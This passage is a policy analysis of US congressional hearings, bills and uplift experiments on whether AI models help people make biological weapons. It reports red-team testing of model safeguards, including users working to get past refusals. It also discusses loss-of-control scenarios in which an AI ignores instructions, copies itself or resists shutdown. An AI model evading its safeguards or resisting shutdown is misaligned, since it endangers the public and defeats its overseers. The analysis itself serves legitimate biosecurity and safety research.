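The third witness was Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization. He said the American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and cost $40 million over several years. Officials at the time considered this the smallest program that could work. In the 1990s the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo carried out many of the same steps with only a handful of trained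 scientists and far less money, though its attempts failed. Since then, new gene-editing methods had made some of the work much cheaper and simpler.

Allen's history supports the view that fewer people and less money are now needed, but most of that change came before modern AI. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, funds and a strong desire to kill but could not make an effective weapon, which suggests that the remaining obstacles were substantial. Its failure does not settle whether a good adviser could have removed them.

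Alstott asked for government oversight at every stage of building an AI system. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would have to report them to the government and check the identity of anyone doing very large computations on them. Developers of frontier models would have to guard against theft and submit to an independent assessment before, during and after training. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. If a model failed, the government could hold it back until the developer fixed the problem.

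He suggested applying the security rules and the assessments to frontier models trained with more than 10^26 total computing operations, which he said was several times more than any existing system had used. The rules would therefore have exempted all the models that he said could already assist attackers. They make more sense as preparation for the next generation, which he considered more dangerous.

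Alstott also said that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, but that none had clear authority to stop someone from releasing a system likely to get millions of people killed. Allen added that the government had too few experts in either AI or biosecurity to run the kind of program the witnesses described.

### Inglesby's testimony to the health committee

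Tom Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Congress the most detailed recommendations on biology. He testified on November 8, 2023, before the HELP Subcommittee on Primary Health and Retirement Security, at a hearing on AI in health care. He expected AI to bring large benefits there, including earlier diagnosis, faster clinical trials and better detection of outbreaks, but he devoted most of his statement to the possibility of a pandemic.

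Inglesby, in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, asked Congress to give two dangers priority over all others in this area:

- AI could make it faster or easier to bring back an especially dangerous virus that is extinct or exists only in laboratories.
- AI could make it possible, faster or easier to create something entirely new that could start a pandemic.

He asked that pandemics take priority because of how much harm they could do. In earlier work on biological threats, he had seen officials pay too little attention to the worst cases, and he feared they would do so again with AI. His request also meant treating some alarming chatbot answers as less important than others.

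Inglesby named language models and biological design tools as separate kinds of system, but wrote that, "taken together", the two could be misused to create either threat. He did not link language models only to old viruses or design tools only to new ones, and his wording allows for someone using both, for instance by asking a chatbot how to operate a specialized tool.

He said that people could misuse these systems "now or in the foreseeable future", and that preliminary evidence pointed to the foreseeable future. He had received briefings on early studies by research teams outside government and found them "quite worrying", but he did not name the teams or describe their results, so senators could not easily assess the evidence. To show that leaders in the AI industry shared his concern, he cited press coverage of the July hearing. He also cited Anthropic's account of its own tests, a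 study that Congress had already heard about from Amodei.

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI nine days before the hearing. Inglesby called the order the strongest action any government had taken on AI, and made three requests to address what it left out.

Inglesby's first request concerned synthetic DNA and similar material. The order directed the White House science office to write a framework for gene synthesis screening, and agencies that fund biological research would then require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Buyers who received no federal money could still use suppliers that did no screening. Inglesby understood that the executive branch had no authority to regulate these buyers, so he asked Congress to let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extend the rule to every buyer in the country and verify that buyers and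 manufacturers complied.

He cited a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 61 percent of Americans supported this extension and 12 percent opposed it. He acknowledged that about 60 percent of the gene synthesis market was outside North America and that an outbreak that began abroad could reach the United States. A rule for American buyers would, at least on paper, cover their orders from foreign suppliers, but it would not cover an attacker who lived and bought elsewhere. He therefore also wanted the executive branch to seek an international agreement.

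Second, Inglesby wanted a rapid report on whether the order adequately addressed the worst biological risks or whether Congress needed to legislate soon. The order already required studies from the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. But the departments did not have to send the studies to Congress, and the studies would not recommend new laws and did not clearly put the worst risks first. He thought ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, was the logical choice to write the report because it already worked on gene synthesis screening and on risky research with pathogens.

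Inglesby's third request was for mandatory testing. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of any red teaming to the government, but it did not require them to do red teaming. Inglesby asked what would happen "in the event of failures" and found no clear answer. He could not identify an agency with the power to inspect a model without the developer's permission, or to act if the model turned out to be dangerous.

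Inglesby asked Congress to require anyone developing a model with serious biological risks to test it, and to assign an agency to audit these models. The agency would also report to Congress on what further powers it needed, such as the power to pause or end a model's development. This was more gradual than Amodei's proposal, which would have barred the sale of any model that failed its tests.

The rule would apply to universities and individuals as well as companies. Inglesby suspected that the executive order covered only companies because nobody else was building frontier models at the time, which could change if the government gave academic researchers much more computing power. He therefore wanted the rule to depend on what a model could do, regardless of who made it. As with Altman's threshold, developers would have to test models that carried serious biological risks, but often could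 not know which models did until they had tested them. Inglesby suggested that the definitions agencies were writing under the order might help.

### Open release, and the hearings in the House

Several of these witnesses worried especially about open-weight models. Inglesby wrote that nobody could recall a model once it was freely available on the internet, so "we will only have one chance to get it right for each release". Matheny had made a similar point in March, when he told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs to be especially cautious about making language models open source if people could misuse them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was discussing harm to children online with him, replied that open release was one way to make AI more transparent, as the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records.

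Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. His written statement, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did not mention biology, but it proposed that developers assess a model's risks before training it and red-team it before deployment. He also wanted companies to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. Three months later Alstott, also of RAND, suggested a threshold of 10,000.

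Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how to keep basic research open without endangering national security. Matheny answered that developers were only beginning to learn how people might misuse the largest models, including to develop biological weapons. He wanted to require some red teaming before anyone published these models. The requirement would still have allowed open release and would not have applied to smaller models.

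Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, defended openness at the same hearing. He told Babin that secrecy slowed the United States more than China, according to the House record. He also said that outsiders could check what copyrighted material had gone into open systems but not closed ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a research team at Twitter, said that when the company let the public examine one of its algorithms, people found faults that her own highly trained staff had missed.

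These are good reasons to value openness, but they do not address Matheny's concern about biology, because outsiders would find a dangerous ability only after the model's release. Delangue's point about competition applies more strongly to a ban than to a test that only the few developers of the largest models would have to run. A test could still delay those developers, but nobody at the hearing estimated by how long.

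Altman took a position between the two. He told senators in May that regulation should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. But he admitted that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

Both of Matheny's House appearances were at hearings on broader subjects. In May 2024, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) listed managing risks from AI and the life sciences as a topic for congressional hearings. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing specifically on AI and biosecurity on December 17, 2025, almost a year after the 118th Congress ended. Jassi Pannu, a physician from Inglesby's center, was one of the witnesses (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025).

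### Who gains, how soon, and where to intervene

| Witness | Who gains | How soon | Which tool | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Adversaries with stolen or copied American technology | No date | Large models; AI that designs pathogens | Computing hardware; tests before release; biodefense |
| Altman | Not specified | Future models | Any model able to help create new biological agents | Licenses for models above a threshold |
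| Alstott | Nonstate groups, and eventually one person | Already, and increasingly | Broadly capable AI | Hardware, training, release and gene synthesis |
| Allen | Terrorist groups and individuals | Costs already falling | Gene editing; AI that designs pathogens | Detection of unfamiliar pathogens in DNA orders |
| Murdick | Little gain from chatbots | No date | Chatbots | DNA screening; care of genomic data |
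| Inglesby | Malicious people in general | Now or in the foreseeable future | Language models and design tools together | All DNA purchases; tests and audits of models |

Amodei's forecast of two to three years was unusually precise and easier to prove wrong than a warning about the foreseeable future. Alstott's claim about existing models was in principle even easier to test, and RAND was already running an experiment that could test it.

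The witnesses agreed most about synthetic DNA. Alstott, Murdick and Inglesby favored screening orders for it, and Allen wanted better screening. Murdick's support is the most telling, because he doubted that chatbots made much difference. An attacker who cannot make genetic material has to obtain it from someone, whether the plan came from an AI system, a textbook or a colleague. Congress could therefore require screening without settling how much difference information from chatbots makes.

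Two witnesses described weaknesses in screening. Alstott noted that gene synthesis machines were becoming cheaper and more common, so a buyer might soon avoid the specialist companies. He proposed that sellers of the machines, and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, also be required to know who their customers were. Allen was concerned that biosecurity rules depend on lists of named pathogens, because an AI system might help someone design a pathogen that is on no list. A screening company would then have to recognize that a sequence was dangerous even though nobody had made or tested it. Allen called research on this problem some of the most promising the government could fund.

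## Did the forecast hold? Experiments on uplift from 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei's July 2023 forecast covered the period to July 2026. By then, AI models did better than most virologists on practical questions about laboratory work, and they helped beginners a great deal with written problems. But in the largest controlled laboratory trial, researchers found no clear evidence that AI helped beginners finish the work. Amodei was right about knowledge, but the public evidence does not show that AI could supply everything else a would-be attacker lacked.

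### What would confirm the forecast

Amodei had warned of a substantial risk that AI without safeguards would fill in every missing step in making a biological weapon. The clearest confirmation would come from comparing people who had an unrestricted model with similar people who had only the internet, and finding that only the first group could make a weapon. Nobody could safely run that experiment. Researchers have used three kinds of test instead:

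- **Questions:** they ask a model expert-level questions and mark its answers.
- **Written work:** they compare the plans or answers that people write with and without a model.
- **Laboratory work:** they compare what people with and without a model can do at the bench, using tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

Laboratory trials come closest to what Amodei forecast. They are also slow and expensive, so there are far more results from question tests.

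Amodei described a risk, and once gave it even odds. A single outcome cannot show whether those odds were sensible. The experiments can only show how far AI had advanced by the date he gave.

### What Congress could read by early 2024

Three experiments were public before the four senators published their roadmap in May 2024. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell cited in their testimony. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND experiment, apparently the one that Jeff Alstott had told senators was unfinished. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial of GPT-4.

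| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of three or four non-scientists, for one hour | None | What each group reported | Alarming advice from chatbots; no effect size |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, over seven weeks | Four teams with the internet only | Experts' score for an attack plan, from 1 to 9 | 0.22 points lower with a model (p = 0.64) |
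| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Half of each group, with the internet only | Accuracy of written answers, from 1 to 10 | 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 for students; neither significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

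The classroom exercise offers the weakest evidence of the three. No group worked without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records, and they wrote that chatbots could not yet lead non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. An hour of questioning could not support their conclusion that language models would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

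RAND's experiment had a control. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction, in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models. No participant could work more than 80 hours. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored how feasible the plans were. Because an attack must be feasible on both counts, the researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 9 for security and 1 for biology would get 3 rather than the average, 5.

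The plans scored an average of 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one. None was good enough for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

The experiment had only 12 teams, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that the data cannot exclude, from about 1.2 points lower with a model to about 0.8 points higher. An extra 0.8 points would have raised the average plan to about 4.3, which still means several flaws on RAND's scale. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the models did not turn bad plans into workable ones.

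Differences between the teams seem to have mattered more than the models did. RAND added two teams with little experience of biology or AI, and although both had a model, their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The best plan came from another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting models to answer questions they are meant to refuse. But RAND attributed this team's success to careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan did not go through the full scoring process. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the study was partly measuring that model's safeguards.

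OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a good deal of time trying to get past its refusals. That may be one reason the students gained less, although they also knew less biology. Graders marked five tasks, covering each stage from the first idea to release, without knowing which answers came from people who had a model.

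OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, and the researchers had set a stricter standard of significance because they were making many comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy, so "not significant" makes the result sound more negative than it was. OpenAI argued that the usual standards may not suit this subject, because they guard mainly against false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much worse.

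The company was surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find online. Because biological attacks had remained rare, it suspected that the lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was a bigger obstacle. Dewey Murdick had told senators something similar the previous September.

RAND and OpenAI had tested only written work. Walsh (2024) objected that RAND may have overstated its findings by announcing that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, since its teams had only made plans. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which began a project with OpenAI that year, also noted that the earlier experiments had focused on written tasks. All three experiments used models from 2023. They gave Congress good reason to doubt that existing chatbots helped an attacker much, but they could not refute a forecast about the models of 2025 and 2026.

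### Models overtake experts on questions

In 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. The leading model answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists on questions in their own areas of expertise, according to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

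Both scores look low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but they could not use AI or consult colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model outscored 94 percent of them. Pannu cited the test when she told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that some models now outperformed expert virologists.

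This strongly supports part of the forecast, because the test covers the kind of knowledge Amodei considered scarce, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. In 2023 Anthropic's testers found that models infrequently reached an expert's level in most areas. Two years later the best model outscored nearly all the experts who took the test.

Later results point the same way. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed a new model, Beam, among the best performers on the text-only part of the virology test. Experts had scored 21.1 percent on those questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) required models to use computer tools to complete tasks that combine biology with software, rather than only answer questions. The leading models matched or beat experts, and one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

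Models still had trouble with some unwritten knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol*, published in August 2026, tested how well models reason about laboratory procedures. The models were good at drawing conclusions from experimental results but worse at tasks that called for an expert's sense of the best or most likely approach.

### Novices with written problems

A beginner may struggle to get knowledge out of a model even if the model scores well on its own. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of written or computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025.

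Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

This result is very different from the mild effect in OpenAI's 2024 trial. The difference doesn't measure progress, because although the models had improved a great deal, the problems, scoring and participants had also changed. Another weakness of the later study is that participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The tasks were also divided unevenly. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between having AI and not, while each of the other 47 typically did a single programming task.

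The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices either asked poor questions or overruled good answers. This suggests that testing a model on questions by itself overstates how much it will help a beginner today, and that beginners could gain more just by getting better at using AI.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more people could now obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse. This is reasonable as a claim about knowledge, but most of the problems had set answers. An attacker would also have to decide what to ask, combine the answers into a plan and carry it out.

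### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

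Participants worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together represented skills used in making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure of success, completing the three central tasks, so that they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

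Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent; p = 0.759). The comparison is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high.

The researchers had assumed much higher success rates when planning the trial: 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit, but it did not show the dramatic one that many people expected.

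Other results were more favorable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8 percent completed with AI and 55.3 percent without it, although that too fell just short of significance. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but it remains possible that there was none.

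The participants' experience helps explain why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On one difficult task, the models often gave wrong technical details. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

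Participants who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. That counts against the idea that they needed to use it more, though better training might still have helped. Participants had received four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model an image of their work.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways, since participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain supplies or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

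The trial also ended only about a month into the period that Amodei named. AI improved considerably over the following year, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the best models. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, they still relied on this trial for their account of novices in the laboratory. They concluded that AI helped more with digital work than with physical work.

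### What developers decided

AI companies strengthened their safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers tests including trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants.

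OpenAI made a similar decision that year about ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI rated the system's biological and chemical capability as "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level and was acting as a precaution.

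Both decisions came close to the start of Amodei's window, but they do not confirm his forecast, because the companies had concluded only that they could not rule out the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI had also set their own thresholds and tested their own products, and each would have faced heavy criticism if it had underestimated the risk.

By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Fable 5.1, the public version, has additional biology safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organizations it has vetted.

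By contrast, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, again with some uncertainty.

Outsiders have few ways to check these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments of the risk. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for biological uplift in partnership with developers, but Pannu told the House that no federal law required companies to report the results of their own safety tests to the center. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described what companies had promised and what experts feared, but cited no government measurement of uplift. The public therefore learns how much the newest models would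 help an attacker mainly from the companies that sell them.

### How much of the forecast came true

Amodei was right about knowledge, and if anything the change came at the early end of his range. By 2025 models could answer practical questions better than nearly all the virologists who took the same test, and novices could use them to outscore experts on several sets of written problems.

The evidence on planning is thinner. RAND compared complete attack plans but used models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues tested much better models, but on separate problems. Even the best AI-assisted plan in Anthropic's trial with novices would have failed. AI clearly helps with parts of a plan, but none of these results shows that it could give a novice a complete, workable one.

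People disagree most about practical skill. The case that Amodei was right relies on what the best models can explain. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis, which argues that researchers have overstated the importance of unwritten knowledge and that trials like the one in Boston therefore understate the risk. Anthropic's judgment of September 2026 also supports this side, though Amodei, who made the forecast, is the company's chief executive.

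However, users can receive correct guidance and still fail. The strongest argument that Amodei was wrong is that beginners in the laboratory who had models with their filters off completed the central tasks no more often than people with a web browser. OpenAI's researchers had already suspected in 2024 that information was not the main obstacle.

A third possibility is that he was right that AI would help but expected it too soon. In the laboratory trial, the AI group got further on almost every step, the models have improved since, and people are still learning to use them. The trial also recruited beginners, who may not pose the greatest risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize a bad answer.

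Amodei's forecast was probably too early as he worded it. He wrote that AI might fill in all the missing pieces, and as of July 2026 nobody has publicly shown that it can. The weaker claim, that AI would give meaningful help to people with some training, seems to have come true roughly on schedule, but the evidence for it comes more from the judgment of developers and experts than from measurements of people doing the work.

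None of this settles whether AI will help create entirely new pathogens, which was Jason Matheny's concern and part of Tom Inglesby's. Chan and colleagues found no published case of researchers using AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirming in a laboratory that it worked, though they thought the barriers were getting lower.

### Why the absence of attacks proves little

The studies and company reports published through 2026 describe no biological attack that AI made possible. This does not show that Amodei was wrong, because he had forecast a capability rather than an attack, and the leading companies had started to strengthen their safeguards by 2025. If no one used a chatbot to make a weapon, the models may have been unable to help, the safeguards may have stopped people, or no capable person may have tried.

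Biological attacks were very rare to begin with. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, and the typical one killed nobody. If the chance of a large biological attack were, say, 1 percent a year and AI doubled it, the chance of three years without one would fall only from 97 percent to 94 percent. Three years without a large attack therefore provide very little evidence about whether AI doubled the risk.

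Safeguards also vary in ways outsiders cannot easily see. In the study of written problems, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Most of them did not use Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study. Companies have since strengthened their safeguards. When a user asks Claude Fable 5 certain questions about biology, the system passes them to a less capable model. It switched models on so many harmless questions that Anthropic narrowed the rule in August 2026, cutting such switches in its tests by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

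Protections on commercial chatbots do not cover specialized tools that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 percent of the biological AI tools that one group of researchers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Most such tools take more skill to use than a chatbot, which may limit misuse for now.

An attack could show that safeguards had failed, but only after it had harmed people. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said it was unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. RAND researchers took a similar view in August 2026, calling biological weapons made with AI a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposing nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

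## How members of Congress described the threat

Members of Congress introduced their first bills on AI and biological weapons in July 2023, before researchers had published the controlled experiments on uplift. Nobody had yet measured the danger, and most members described it in terms of subjects they already worked on. Some spoke of a public health emergency and others of a national security threat. Senator Richard Blumenthal treated it as part of the wider danger of AI escaping human control, while Senator Josh Hawley worried more about the power of the companies that make AI. These descriptions overlapped, but they suggested that different committees and agencies should handle the problem, and not all of them implied new duties for AI companies.

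### A health emergency to prepare for

On July 18, 2023, a week before Dario Amodei testified, Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills that would have required health officials to study and plan for the risks of AI. Both senators described an emergency that the government should prepare for. In a statement from the Office of Senator Markey (2023), Markey said that the government had fallen behind on the dangers of earlier technologies and could not do so again, and Budd said it "must not be caught flat-footed".

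Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, sponsored a House bill on risk assessment. Eshoo warned that people could use AI to design lethal new agents or bring back some of the worst pathogens in history, according to Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* (2022) reports that she wrote to White House officials about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

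Markey and Budd both sat on HELP, the Senate health committee, and their bill assigned the work to ASPR and its parent department. In the House, the bill went to the health subcommittee of Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, 2023). Health officials can plan for an outbreak and stock medicines, but ASPR has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, so this approach placed no requirements on AI developers.

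*Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, published by Senator Budd's office, cited a journal article on using AI to design toxic chemicals and a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no comparison group. This modest evidence was a reasonable basis for ordering a study, though it would have been a weak one for restricting a technology.

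Members who approached the subject through health also tended to mention the benefits of AI. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and a physician, chaired the House hearing on AI and biology in December 2025 and began with drug discovery and patient care. He then said the government had to keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*.

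### A danger from terrorists and rival states

At the September 2023 hearing where Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick testified, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said he was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and he doubted that senators could write detailed safeguards themselves. He said he would start as the head of a large company would, by putting someone in charge who would then hire experts on each threat.

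Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She wanted AI that criminals could not easily abuse and, in time, hardware that would run only safe systems. Murdick replied that he knew of no clear way to build such controls into hardware, according to the record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

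The fullest statement of this view is a letter of April 16, 2024, that Romney wrote with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, a Maine independent (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). The senators feared that terrorists or hostile governments might one day use advanced AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They proposed requiring developers of the most advanced future models to obtain a license before releasing them.

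The four senators suggested that the overseer could be the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a body drawn from several agencies. They did not suggest the Department of Health and Human Services, which Markey and Budd had put in charge, although the overseer could borrow biosecurity experts from elsewhere in government. The group chose Commerce in the bill they introduced in December 2024, with Hassan as a fifth sponsor, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

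The senators conceded in their letter that a determined person, especially one with expertise, could already find much of the relevant information online. They worried about a single tool that would gather it for people without expertise. They cited RAND's 2023 report on its experiment with attack plans, but did not mention the results RAND had since published, which showed no benefit from the models of the time.

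Members of Congress also treated terrorists and hostile states as one problem, though the two need different kinds of help from AI. A state can hire its own experts, so it would probably gain most from a model that designs something new, and it might be able to train one itself. Checking customers' identities might stop a small terrorist group but would not stop a government with its own AI.

The senators were cautious because rival states were also competitors. Moran wanted American innovators to keep "a competitive edge over our adversaries", and Romney hoped to act without hampering innovation, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. These concerns help explain why the group limited its proposal to models more powerful than any yet built.

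Other members used the language of arms control, in which "proliferation" usually means the spread of weapons to new countries or groups. On July 24, 2023, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, urged the administration to get AI vendors to adopt license terms and monitoring to prevent "proliferation activity", including the production of biological or chemical agents (Office of Senator Warner (2023)).

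Preparing for an outbreak and denying weapons to enemies are compatible goals, but misjudging the danger from AI has different consequences for each. If AI adds little danger, better epidemic planning will still help in a natural epidemic, while a licensing system will have delayed useful products for little benefit. If AI adds a lot of danger, a plan that takes effect only when an outbreak begins will be too late to protect the first victims.

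Many members described the threat as a matter of both health and national security. Markey called health security "an issue of national security". In January 2024 Representative Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, moderated a panel on biosecurity and the weaponization of AI. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressman Brad Wenstrup Moderates Panel Discussion at the Ronald Reagan Institute* (2024), the committee's chairman, Mike Turner, praised Wenstrup's work on biodefense and linked the subject to COVID-19. The agency named in a member's proposal was therefore a better guide to the remedy than the member's description of the danger.

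### A virus made by AI "on its own"

Blumenthal opened the hearing of July 25, 2023 by saying that the people he met in Connecticut and elsewhere were frightened by the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control device that might create pandemic viruses, either because people had designed it to do harm or by mistake. Later he spoke of superhuman AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply.

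Amodei had warned about misuse, in which an AI system helps a person who wants a weapon. Blumenthal's example illustrates what researchers call loss of control, because the system pursues a harmful aim that its makers and users never intended.

A law against misuse can punish people who misuse AI, require companies to check who their customers are, or make dangerous genetic material harder to buy. It can also keep powerful models away from anyone who would remove their safeguards. Safety testers would try to find out how much a malicious user could learn. An off switch would help only if the company still controlled the model, because the company could not shut down a terrorist's private copy.

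If the danger is loss of control, there may be no criminal to deter, and vetting every customer might not make the system any safer. Testers would need to know whether the system ignores instructions, copies itself or resists being turned off. The law might limit what it could do without human approval and require a reliable way to shut it down. A model can pass tests for loss of control and still fail tests for misuse, because one that obeyed every order would be both easy to control and very useful to a terrorist.

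Some measures would help against both dangers. Companies could report dangerous incidents and protect their models from theft, and DNA screening might catch an order whether a person or an AI system placed it. The single agency Blumenthal wanted could also handle both dangers, but a bill would still have to specify which tests the agency should run.

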